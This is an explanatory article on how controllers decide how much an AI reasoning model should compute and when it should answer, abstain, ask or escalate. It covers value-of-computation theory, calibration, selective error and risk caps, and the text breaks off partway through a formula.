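# Risk-aware control of AI reasoning: how much to compute, and when to answer, abstain or escalate

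## What does a controller of AI reasoning decide?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate working before it answers. The amount of working can vary, and the model doesn't have to answer at all. A controller is the part of the system that decides what the model does next. It has to weigh the time and money spent on more working against the harm a wrong answer would do to whatever depends on it.

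Take the question "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?", which comes from a public collection of real search queries. Merry Clayton sang on the record and Lisa Fischer sang the part on tour. The question therefore has two right answers, and a model may know both of them, one or neither. At each moment before it replies, the system can:

- generate more reasoning, carrying on from the working so far;
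- draw another sample, which means running the model again from the start, with some randomness, to see whether the same name comes out;
- check the answer, for example by looking up the album credits;
- answer with the best name it has;
- abstain, giving no answer and leaving the question unresolved;
- ask the user whether they mean the record or the tour;
- escalate, passing the question to a stronger model or a person, at a cost.

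Whether a model should answer, ask the user to clarify or abstain depends on what it is missing. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,832 questions, a little over half of them ambiguous. Supplying the intended reading in advance raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash from 59.1% to 68.7%, but that of the much smaller Qwen3-8B only from 33.1% to 33.7%. Qwen3-8B mostly lacked the facts under any reading, so asking the user would have helped very little and abstaining would have been better. By default, all six models rarely asked or abstained.

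### Where the computation goes

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the computation a response requires grows roughly in line with its length. The simplest way to use more computation is therefore to produce a longer chain of reasoning. A system can also make several separate attempts and take a vote among them, or verify its work by running code, searching for a source, or having a second model grade the result. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) estimates the total computation for $k$ attempts at about $k(C_p + C_v) + C_o$, where $C_p$ is the computation needed to produce one attempt, $C_v$ to check it, and $C_o$ to coordinate the process.

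The benefit of extra computation varies widely. Suppose a model gets a question right 30% of the time, independently on each attempt. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right is $1 - 0.7^k$, or 83% for five attempts and 97% for ten, so the second five attempts add much less than the first five. If the model never gets the question right, more attempts add nothing. Even when one of the attempts is right, the system has to be able to pick it out. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) also concludes from the wider literature that extra computation helps only where the model produces useful candidates and the system can evaluate them reliably.

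Errors that recur across attempts are the awkward case. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a survey, point out that voting removes mistakes that vary from sample to sample and may leave shared ones untouched. In one older experiment they cite, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on grade-school mathematics, but only from 79.0% to 80.7% on commonsense questions. If every sample contains the same slip in arithmetic, the vote will return the slip. The better purchase there is a program that does the sum. On problems with large numbers, OpenAI's Codex scored 23.1% when it reasoned in prose and 61.2% when it wrote code for a computer to run. (Cai and colleagues add, rightly, that comparisons like these don't prove which kind of error was at work.)

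Longer reasoning also stops helping, sometimes early. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, cut the reasoning of six open models at many points and generated 16 answers from each cut. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and final accuracy was 9.03 percentage points below that peak. A larger share of tokens after the peak did not necessarily mean a larger loss of accuracy. On a set of competition mathematics problems, 78.8% of tokens came after the peak and accuracy fell by 1.83 points, while on graduate-level science questions the figures were 61.4% and 16.98 points.

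These numbers overstate what a real controller could achieve, because Guan and colleagues picked each peak in hindsight. The highest of many estimates, each based on 16 answers, will also be partly luck. Still, *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) cites other work in which models reached a correct solution, kept reasoning and revised it into a wrong one. Thinking less is no safer as a general rule than thinking more, because models also abandon promising lines of thought too soon. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a finding that wrong responses on hard benchmarks switched between lines of thought 418% more often than right ones.

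The question alone also doesn't determine how much to compute. When Guan and colleagues compared pairs of reasoning chains from the same model on the same question, the share of tokens after the peak differed by 20 percentage points on average. A controller that fixes the reasoning budget, the limit on computation for a task, before the model starts cannot adjust for this difference, so the controller has to monitor each attempt as it runs.

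### Three places to put the controller

Cai and colleagues distinguish reasoning from control by function. Reasoning proposes the next step, and control decides whether to commit to it, verify it, branch into alternatives, roll back or abstain. One network may do both, or something else may handle control.

In many current products, the controller is part of the model's learned behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, the model determines when and how much to think. Developers can choose among five levels of "effort", but they cannot switch thinking off or set a token budget for it, and requests that try to do so return an error. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that effort also controls how much Claude verifies and how far it works before checking in, and that at low effort it tends to ask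 the user for context rather than spend tokens finding it. Outside instructions have limited influence on this kind of controller. In Anthropic's tests, a prompt instruction to answer directly did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

A separate trained model can do the job instead. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the company trained the router on when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. In December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for free users and subscribers to its Go plan, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported. By August 2026, users made part of the controller's decision themselves. Plus and Pro subscribers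 had one model for both quick and deep answers, with a slider for the amount of thought, and free users had a "Think" button, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026).

Research versions make finer-grained decisions. In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter controller to steer a reasoning model whose weights stayed fixed. At paragraph breaks, the controller reads the working and picks one of four actions: continue, be more concise, skip ahead, or stop and conclude. Its training rewarded correct answers, and favoured shorter ones among them. With a 7-billion-parameter reasoner, average accuracy rose by 4.7 points while the text shrank by 53.3%. The controller also worked with reasoners absent from its training, though it didn't always improve their accuracy. With one 32-billion-parameter model, average accuracy went from 62.3% to 62.1%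 while the text shrank by 45.6%.

The simplest design is a rule outside the model that compares a number with a threshold to choose the next action. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-writing method that measures the model's uncertainty at the start of a new line. If the uncertainty is above the threshold, the model reasons before writing the code, and if it is below, the model writes the code straight away. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent rates how underspecified the request is at each step and asks the user for clarification if the rating reaches the threshold. Such rules are easy to read and quick to change. Zhang and colleagues warn that they are also brittle and sensitive to the choice of threshold, whereas trained policies take more resources but adapt better to a particular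 domain.

### Confidence scores and calibration

A threshold rule can be no better than the confidence score it uses. A confidence score is any number used to judge how likely an answer is to be right, whether or not it is a true probability. Four kinds are common.

Token probabilities take almost no extra computation to obtain, because the model already computes one for every token it writes. They suit short, direct answers. But if a reasoning model has concluded, for example, that a singer is Merry Clayton after several pages of working, it is almost certain to write that name, so the name's probability reveals little about the model's uncertainty. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) makes this point, noting that the uncertainty is spread through the reasoning and that researchers have not agreed on how to aggregate it.

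Stated confidence is the percentage a model gives when asked how confident it is. Getting it takes little compute and works with any model, but it is rather unreliable. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small models for their confidence in three formats and found little correlation between the formats (rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.25). The models put their confidence at 90 or more out of 100 in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. When they were allowed to pass on those same questions, under a scoring rule that deducted two points for a wrong answer, they passed on 26.8% of them. *Reported Confidence in LLMs* found that in 15 of 16 tests on reasoning models, stated confidence tracked the model's commitment to its answer more closely than the answer's correctness.

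A controller can measure agreement between samples without asking the model how confident it is. It might draw ten answers, group those that mean the same, and measure the size of the largest group, but the model then has to generate all ten. The remaining option is a probe, a small classifier that requires access to the model's internal activations. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes outperformed stated confidence on factual recall, logic and mathematics. However, a probe may be relying on superficial cues. Ghosh and colleagues found that in nine of eleven tests on factual recall, a word-count classifier given only the question predicted whether the samples would disagree about as well as a probe on the model's early layers did.

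Confidence scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A controller also needs scores that discriminate, meaning they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right on 28% of questions and reports 28% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a controller tell right answers from wrong ones. Ghosh and colleagues measured both properties on 842 questions. Stated confidence, after rescaling, had about half the calibration error of sample agreement (0.037 against 0.070), largely because it stayed close to the average. Sample agreement was twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the ranking may not hold for larger ones, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which score looks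 better can depend on the method of comparison, even when the answers stay the same.

A controller that holds back the most doubtful fifth of its questions needs only discrimination, the ability to rank answers by how likely they are to be correct. It also needs calibration if it multiplies probabilities by losses, because the probabilities themselves must then be accurate. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) argues that no existing score both takes little compute and gives trustworthy probabilities. It tries to achieve both by training a model to state the confidence given by a calibrated probe.

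### Counting the mistakes

Once a system may decline to answer, "accuracy" becomes ambiguous. Three measures replace it. Coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers. The wrong-submission rate is the number of wrong answers given, as a share of all questions, including those left unanswered. Selective error is the same number of wrong answers as a share of the questions answered. Here are three invented controllers around one model, each facing the same 100 questions:

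| Controller | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Coverage | Wrong-submission rate | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 70 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Abstains when doubtful | 64 | 16 | 20 | 80% | 16% | 20% |
| Abstains on most questions | 15 | 5 | 80 | 20% | 5% | 25% |

The wrong-submission rate equals coverage times selective error, so a system can lower it just by keeping quiet. The bottom controller does exactly that. It submits the fewest wrong answers of the three, yet an answer from it is less trustworthy than one from the controller above it. (Work on repeated sampling also uses the word "coverage", for the chance that at least one sample is right. That is a different quantity.)

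Published accuracy can rise because a model abstains on questions it would have answered wrongly. Baan and colleagues gave each model ten of its own sampled answers and let it choose whether to answer, ask or abstain. With the best of three prompts, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 40.1% to 63.8%. They computed accuracy only on the answered questions, so it equals one minus selective error, and abstention drove most of the gain for this model. Readers benefit because a larger share of the answers they see is correct, but the gain does not mean the model solved 50% more questions.

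### What makes a controller risk-aware

A risk-aware controller weighs how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose a system is 95% sure of its answer to a pub-quiz question and 95% sure of a drug dose for a child. We assign a loss of 1 to a wrong quiz answer, 1,000 to a wrong dose, and 5 to consulting a pharmacist, who we assume is always right. The expected loss from answering is then 0.05 for the quiz question and 50 for the dose, so the system should answer the quiz question and escalate the dose, even though it is equally confident in both.

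Cai and colleagues write the general rule as

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[L(s,a)],$$

where $b$ is the controller's belief about the true state $s$ of the solution, and $L(s,a)$ is the loss from taking action $a$ in that state. They present it as an idealisation, since current models hold no explicit belief of this kind. Plenty of controllers don't attempt it. MetaCtrl's training reward, for one, applies the same penalty to every wrong answer, and none of its four actions is to abstain. It economises on effort and has no view about stakes.

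Researchers studied both when to abstain and how much to compute before language models existed. C. K. Chow's *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957) gave character-reading machines a reject option, which let them refuse a doubtful character instead of guessing. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) worked out how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more. The cut-off for rejection depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection. In the late 1980s Eric Horvitz asked how a system with limited computing resources should decide when to stop deliberating and act, and in 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave that question its standard form. As *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) summarises it, the value of each possible computation is the expected improvement in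 the final decision minus a penalty for performing it, and an agent should stop thinking when no remaining computation has a positive value.

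## When is more thinking worth its cost?

Russell and Wefald's rule compares the decision a system would make now with the one it would make after another computation. Let $b$ be the system's current belief about how good each action is, and $b'$ the belief it will hold once computation $c$ has finished. In the notation of De Sabbata and colleagues, the value of the computation is

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbb{E}_{b'\sim P(b'\mid c)}\Big[\max_{a}\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b']\Big]-\max_{a}\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b]-\mathrm{cost}(c).$$

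The first term is the expected value of the best action after the computation, averaged over the results it might produce. The second is the value of the best action now, and the third is the cost of computing, in the same units. The computation might be another page of reasoning, a second sample or a test of the answer. (Escalation fits too, with the stronger model's fee as the cost.)

A computation that cannot change the decision is worth nothing, however much the system learns from it. If the system will give the same answer whatever the result, some results will make that answer look better and others worse, but its expected value, averaged over all possible results, is the same as before the computation. The first two terms therefore cancel, leaving only the cost.

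Suppose a model answers correctly with probability 0.7. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. Before replying, the system can run a check that passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Over 100 questions, the check passes on average 63 right answers and 6 wrong ones, and fails 7 right answers and 24 wrong ones.

With a penalty of 1, answering everything earns 70 − 30 = 40 points, or 0.40 a question. Answering only after a pass earns 63 − 6 = 57 points, or 0.57. The check is therefore worth up to 0.17 a question, and the system should run it if it costs less than that. With a penalty of 3, answering everything would lose 20 points, so the best choice now is to abstain, for 0. Checking first earns 63 − 18 = 45 points, which makes the check worth up to 0.45. The same arithmetic for a very low and a very high penalty gives a different picture:

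| Penalty for a wrong answer | Best choice without the check | Its value | Value of checking first | Most the check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Answer | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 1 | Answer | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| 3 | Abstain | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 12 | Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 0.2, the system should answer even after a failed check, because 7 right answers outweigh 24 wrong ones. With a penalty of 12, it should abstain even after a pass. In both cases the check can't change the decision. The check is most valuable, at 0.49, when the penalty is about 2.33 and answering and abstaining are equally good beforehand. Raising the penalty can therefore make a check more valuable or make it useless.

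This depends on the 0.7 being accurate. If the model is really right 95% of the time and the penalty is 1, the system should answer whether or not the check passes, so any money spent on the check is wasted.

### One step at a time

The formula treats the computation as the last one before the decision. To value it properly, a system would also have to consider every later computation that this one might make worthwhile, which is usually far too much work. The common shortcut is to value each available computation as if it were the last, run the best one if its value is positive, and then repeat the process.

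In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald called this the single-step assumption. They used it even though they showed that it does not hold in general. Their program for the board game Othello soundly beat alpha-beta search, the standard method of the time, while examining significantly fewer positions.

The approximation fails when two computations help only together. Go back to the penalty of 12, where a single check is worth nothing. Suppose the system can run a second check with the same pass rates, and that the two checks make their mistakes independently. Out of 100 questions, 56.7 right answers and 1.2 wrong ones will pass both. Answering only those earns 56.7 − 14.4 = 42.3 points, or 0.42 a question. If each check costs 0.05, and the system runs the second only after the first has passed, it nets about 0.34. A one-step controller never finds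 this out. It sees that the first check cannot change its decision, and it abstains. (If the second check repeats the mistakes of the first, the one-step controller is right after all.)

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, proved that whenever the one-step rule recommends a computation, the optimal policy would also compute. The one-step rule can therefore stop too early but not too late, provided that its probabilities are right. In their simulations with 25 options, the rule soon reached a point where no single sample could change its choice, and its performance stopped improving even when further samples carried only a small penalty.

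### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

The full treatment makes thinking itself a sequential decision problem. The states are beliefs, and the actions are computations, plus one action that stops and commits to a decision. Each computation costs something and moves the system to a new belief. If $V(b)$ is the most the system can expect to earn from belief $b$ onwards, then

$$V(b)=\max\Big\{\max_{a}\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b],\ \max_{c}\big(\mathbb{E}_{b'}[V(b')]-\mathrm{cost}(c)\big)\Big\}.$$

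The difference from the one-step rule is the $V(b')$ on the right, which includes the option of thinking further.

We can solve the two-check example by working backwards. With a penalty of 12, answering beats abstaining only when the probability of being right is above 12/13, or about 0.923. The system starts with a probability of 0.70. Passing one check raises it to 0.913, just below the threshold, and passing a second raises it to 0.979, where answering is worth 0.73. Once the first check has passed, the second has an 84% chance of passing, so running it is worth 0.84 × 0.73 − 0.05, or about 0.56. The first check has a 69% chance of passing, so running it is worth 0.69 × 0.56 − 0.05, which matches the earlier figure of 0.34.

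Hay and colleagues also proved that the optimal policy runs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the example, knowing for certain whether the answer was right would be worth 0.7, so at 0.05 per check, the average cannot exceed 14. A single run may have no such limit. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time. A simulated success followed by a simulated failure leaves the system's belief unchanged, so if sampling was worthwhile before, it still is. An unlucky system can therefore keep sampling for any length of time, and the total cost can exceed what the decision was worth even though each sample was worthwhile when it was taken.

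They also found that the value of a computation depends on the other options available. In one of their examples, option A pays −1.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, option B pays 0.25 or 1.75, and the system can look up either one for 0.2 or take a fallback with a known payoff. If the fallback pays 0, the system should look up A first. If it pays 1, the system should look up B first, because it can take the fallback if B turns out to pay only 0.25. For a controller, the fallback is often to abstain or ask a person, so changing the payoff of doing so can change which check the controller should run, as well as whether it should run one.

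Exact solutions are practical only for small problems, so Hay and colleagues tried a compromise that plans any number of computations ahead, but for only one option at a time. It clearly beat the one-step rule in the 25-option simulations. For the board game Go, they used rough upper limits on the value of each further simulated game, stopped simulating when these limits fell below a fixed threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations allowed per move, this version won 64% of its games against a standard search method.

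### When the world moves while the system thinks

So far, the only downside of thinking has been a fee. But when a Mars rover plans a route as a sandstorm approaches, its situation also changes while it thinks. Lin and co-authors (2015) studied this harder problem in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*.

The underlying task is a Markov decision process, in which each action has a known cost and leads to new states with known probabilities. The aim is to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. One special action, NOP (for "no operation"), lets the agent's planner run for a step while the world carries on. Lin and co-authors define a second decision process on top of the first. Its state combines the state of the world with the planner's internal configuration. At each step the agent either thinks, by choosing NOP, or takes the action its planner currently recommends.

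Deciding whether to keep planning provably takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner to completion. The decision problem is also P-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. But the proof constructs this problem by running the planner to the end and recording every configuration on the way, so the agent would finish planning before it could decide whether to continue.

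In their practical version, the agent makes the one-step assumption that it will never think again after the present step, and estimates how much one more round of planning would improve its plan. To make this estimate possible, they chose a planner that keeps an upper bound on the cost of each action and lowers the bound as it runs. They assumed that the next drop in a bound would be between zero and the size of the previous drop. The agent thinks if the expected improvement exceeds the cost of that round, and it repeats the estimate at every step, so it can still think later.

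They tested this on simulated 100-by-100 grids with winds that pushed the agent about. Whether thinking paid depended on what happened to the agent meanwhile:

- In the simplest grid, the agent stayed put while it thought. The initial rule of thumb cost about ten times as much as the best plan (1,089 against 103.9 in one set of runs), so there was plenty to gain. The controller beat every fixed schedule of thinking, including the best one in hindsight.
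- In another, thinking and acting both cost roughly ten times more in the starting square than elsewhere. The controller moved away first and did most of its thinking where it was cheaper.
- In a third, the wind carried the agent along as it thought, nearly always away from the goal. Thinking for one to three steps and then acting was close to optimal, and the controller gained little. It did well in many runs, but in some the wind blew it into a square it had never visited. With no record there of how its bounds were changing, it had to think again, and the wind blew it further.
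- The last grid added a helpful wind along the northern edge, which gave a drifting agent a way back. The controller did much better there.

The last two grids differ only in that wind, so the controller's performance suffered in the third mainly because it could not undo a bad decision to think. These are toy worlds, but the same should apply to any agent with a deadline.

Lin and co-authors also tried predicting several rounds of thinking ahead. In theory, this should correct the one-step rule's tendency to stop too early, but performance got worse because each prediction relied on the previous one and the errors accumulated. The theoretical case against the one-step rule is sound, but it assumes that a system can accurately predict how its own thinking will go.

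### Deciding how long to decide

Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, point out that the resources a system uses to reason about its reasoning are no longer available for solving the problem, and they ask how best to divide the total between the two. But working out the best division also takes effort, and so does working out how much effort to put into that. The regress objection is that this never ends, so the idea of an optimal amount of thought makes no sense for an agent with limited resources.

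Lipman (1991) formalized the objection in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*. Suppose someone must choose between \$100 and a prize that depends on whether a given 500-digit number is prime. They have all the information they need but still don't know which to take. The available actions form a set $D_0$. Adding every way of deciding between them, such as running a program to test the number, gives a larger set $D_1$. The person may also be unsure how well these methods work, so $D_2$ adds ways of choosing a method, and so on. Lipman asked whether any set of options already contains every way of thinking about the options in it.

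Going up through all the whole numbers generally leaves the collection incomplete, because a procedure that uses one new computation from each level belongs to no single level. Lipman continued the construction using the transfinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond an infinite sequence. If there is some limit on how much a person can learn from a single computation, the construction always reaches a level after which nothing new is added. The person's options then include every way of improving their view of those options, and they only have to pick whichever looks best. It is therefore consistent to model a limited agent as choosing what it sees as the best way to think.

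Lipman's result answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't help anyone build a system because, as Lipman acknowledges, it is nonconstructive. It shows that a closed set of options exists but not how to find one. The agent may also be badly wrong about which option is best.

Philosophers have been less satisfied. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014), Hanti Lin says the task is to explain what makes it rational to stop deliberating at some finite point, as people do every day. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, objects that the higher levels of Lipman's hierarchy have little to do with any problem a limited agent faces. Letting the agent stop once its choice is good enough doesn't help, since it may have to deliberate about what counts as good enough. Thorstad would judge each level separately, treating how to act and how to deliberate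 as different questions, each with its own best answer. At the higher levels the best answer may well be to do nothing, because the effort of twelfth-order deliberation would outweigh any benefit.

A controller seems worth using if it saves more computation than it uses, which can be measured, even if it doesn't find the ideal amount of thinking about thinking. Engineers already do something close to this. One approach is a fixed rule that takes little computation. The estimates in Lin and co-authors' controller take time that grows in proportion to the number of actions, and Hay and colleagues set the stopping threshold for their Go program beforehand by playing trial games. The other approach is to train the controller, so that most of the computation for deciding how to think happens before the system receives a problem. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe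 a similar idea in models of human thought, where people learn from experience which way of thinking suits which kind of problem.

Either way, a designer ends the regress by setting a rule. That rule may be wrong for a new kind of problem, and the system will not revise it while running.

### Value of computation as a training reward

De Sabbata and colleagues took the second route with language models in 2024. They scored each written chain of reasoning $z$, for a question $x$ with correct answer $y$, by

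$$R(x,y,z)=\log \pi(y\mid z,x)-\log \pi(y\mid x)-\gamma\, l(z).$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives the correct answer without reasoning first, $\pi(y\mid z,x)$ is that probability after the reasoning chain $z$, and $l(z)$ is the number of tokens in the chain. The constant $\gamma$ sets the penalty per token. A chain scores well if it makes the correct answer much more likely and uses few tokens.

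For training, the model wrote four chains for each question, and the researchers kept those that scored above the average for that question. They trained the original model on these chains, then repeated the process with the improved model, for five rounds in all. The questions covered school science, common sense, school mathematics and logical deduction. The main comparison was STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on its own chains whenever they reach the right answer, whatever their length.

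| Base model | Method | Accuracy (rescaled) | Tokens written per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Prompting with worked examples | 34.8% | 262 |
| | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| | Value-of-computation reward | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompting with worked examples | 56.4% | 254 |
| | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| | Value-of-computation reward | 63.5% | 146 |

Models trained with the new reward clearly saved tokens, using 23% and 32% fewer than STaR, but their small gains in accuracy over STaR could be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap. De Sabbata and colleagues also split the questions by whether the model could answer them without any reasoning. The trained models shortened their reasoning more on the questions that didn't need it. On the smaller model, chains for these easy questions were up to 50.3% shorter than those for the hard ones.

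The reward differs slightly from Russell and Wefald's quantity, though, because it measures how much more likely the right answer becomes, not whether the decision improves. A chain that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.2 earns 0.69 before the token penalty, though the model will probably still get the question wrong. With two possible answers, going from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the preferred answer from wrong to right but earns only 0.20. The method also has no reward for abstaining and no penalty that depends on the stakes. It trains models to reason economically, as intended, but the models tested were small and predate the current generation of reasoning systems.

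### Learning when to plan and when to react

Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, instead trained a separate controller for simulated robots and game-like agents that must reach a goal quickly. The agent has a fast reactive policy, four neural networks that map observations directly to actions. Labiosa and Hanna trained these networks to imitate a planner on half of the tasks, so the policy often does badly on the rest. The agent also has the planner itself, which searches ahead over a short, medium or long horizon. Each action takes one unit of time, and planning adds half a unit for every step planned.

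The controller doesn't see the full state of the world, because it might then fail on unfamiliar tasks just as the reactive policy does. It receives an uncertainty score from the reactive networks, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, together with the same figures from its last few decisions. Reinforcement learning then trains it to minimise the total time spent planning and acting. Across 30 training runs, it beat every fixed strategy on all five tasks:

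| Task | Learned controller | Always react | Best fixed planning horizon | Controller's choices that were reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes onto targets | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 (medium) | 44% |
| Fetching a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 (medium) | 24% |
| Moving a robot arm past obstacles | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 (long) | 77% |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 (long) | 51% |
| Continuous navigation | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 (short) | 20% |

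The first three columns give average times, so lower is better. The gains are large for the boxes and the robot arm and slight for the door and the navigation task. No single planning horizon was best for every task, so a designer using a fixed strategy would have to know which one suited the task.

When Labiosa and Hanna removed the uncertainty score, the average cost over the five tasks rose from 24.1 to 36.8. Removing the record of recent decisions raised it more, to 43.5. Without this record, the controller can't distinguish an agent that is making progress from one that is stuck against an obstacle. Most of this increase came from the box-pushing and robot-arm tasks, however, and in the maze the controller did just as well without the record.

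The controller planned less often as the penalty for planning increased, even on unfamiliar tasks where the reactive policy was poor. But the mix of short, medium and long plans hardly changed, so it had learned when to plan but not how far ahead. When the researchers added random errors to the agent's movements, long plans fell from about 20% of choices to about 5%, because the agent carries out each plan to the end without revising it. In another experiment, on three of the tasks, the reactive policy kept learning from the planner's solutions. The policy's uncertainty fell, and the controller gradually stopped planning altogether.

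Labiosa and Hanna gave the planner a perfect model of a world where nothing moved while it planned, so the danger that trapped Lin and co-authors' agent could not arise. They also compared the controller only with fixed strategies and with reduced versions of itself. A hand-set threshold on the uncertainty score might have done nearly as well without any training.

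## Which kind of risk should the controller limit?

The value of a check depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, and someone has to specify that harm. Some operators can, because they know what it costs to correct a wrong invoice, for example, and their controller can minimise expected loss. Others find it easier to set a limit, such as "no more than 5% of answers wrong", and their controller can keep the error rate under that limit. For operators who worry mainly about a rare disaster, the controller can limit the average loss in the worst cases. These criteria sometimes lead to different decisions about whether to answer the same question.

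### Putting a price on mistakes

Suppose again that a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ. If the system is right with probability $p$, answering earns $p-\lambda(1-p)$ on average, which beats abstaining when

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The system should therefore answer only if its probability of being right is above 0.5 when the penalty is 1, 0.75 when it is 3, and 0.9 when it is 9. In general, for a penalty of λ, the odds of being right have to be better than λ to 1.

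Chow's 1970 rule for character-reading machines is the same rule in other units. Chow gave costs to an error, a rejection and a correct reading. The machine rejects a character when the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds

$$t=\frac{C_{\text{reject}}-C_{\text{correct}}}{C_{\text{error}}-C_{\text{correct}}}.$$

If the loss is λ for an error, 0 for a rejection and −1 for a correct reading, then $t$ is $1/(1+\lambda)$, which gives the same threshold on $p$. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the abstention methods of today's language models back to this rule.

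*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) sets the threshold directly. A right answer earns $1-\tau$ and a wrong one loses $\tau$, so the system should answer when $p$ is above $\tau$. At a fixed threshold, the average score over a set of questions is coverage × (1 − selective error − τ). With a threshold of 0.9, a system scores above zero only if more than 90% of the answers it gives are right.

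Abstaining can also lose points. If leaving a question open is worth $v$ points instead of 0, the threshold becomes $(\lambda+v)/(1+\lambda)$. With a penalty of 3 and a customer whose annoyance at getting no answer loses half a point ($v=-0.5$), the threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.625. Delay and computing bills can be included in the same way. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) combines the money spent, a price for each second of waiting and a price for each error into one reward, and uses it to compare single models, routers and cascades, which try models in turn from cheap to expensive.

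The rule applies to each question separately, but it needs calibrated probabilities. With a penalty of 3, a model that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time will answer and lose an average of 0.2 points per question.

### Capping the error rate

A system can always meet a cap on the wrong-submission rate by abstaining on everything, but it can't meet a cap on selective error that way, because selective error is undefined (zero divided by zero) when the system gives no answers.

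The gap between the two can be large. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) limits an 8-billion-parameter model to wrong submissions on 6.5% of all mathematics problems. On Omni-MATH, the model stayed within the limit, submitting right answers to 16.7% of the problems and wrong answers to 5.8%. It therefore answered 22.5% of the problems, and 26% of those answers were wrong. On another set, with the same limit and a larger token budget, it submitted 39.1% right and 5.9% wrong, a selective error of 13%. A limit on wrong submissions across all problems may be enough for an operator concerned with total mistakes, but someone deciding whether to believe an answer they have received needs a limit on selective error.

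Either cap also differs from a penalty because whether it allows an answer can depend on the other questions the system receives. Suppose a system is right 98% of the time on half of its questions and 84% of the time on the rest, and the limit on selective error is 10%. If it answers everything, 9% of its answers are wrong, which is within the cap. Without the easier half, the error rate would be 16%, so the cap would rule out some answers it previously allowed. If a right answer instead earned 1 point and a wrong answer lost 9, the system would abstain on the harder questions in both situations, because answering them would lose 0.6 points per question on average.

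So under a cap, whether one person gets an answer depends on what other people asked. That seems hard to defend when each answer affects a different person, though it may suit a firm that bears all the losses itself. Caps are popular because they are easy to state and audit, and because an operator can choose the threshold by counting errors, without needing calibrated probabilities.

### Enforcing a cap with limited data

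Suppose an operator has a calibration set of 300 questions with known answers and wants to submit wrong answers to at most 6.5% of questions. If the operator lowers the confidence threshold until 19 wrong answers pass, which is 6.3% of 300, the threshold is fitted to those particular questions, and the error rate on new questions may well be higher. Three standard methods leave a margin for this.

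Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, use upper confidence bounds. For each threshold they take the average loss on the calibration set and compute a bound that the true average stays below with probability at least $1-\delta$. They then start from the strictest threshold and relax it for as long as the bound stays under the limit. The simplest bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, adds a margin of

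$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

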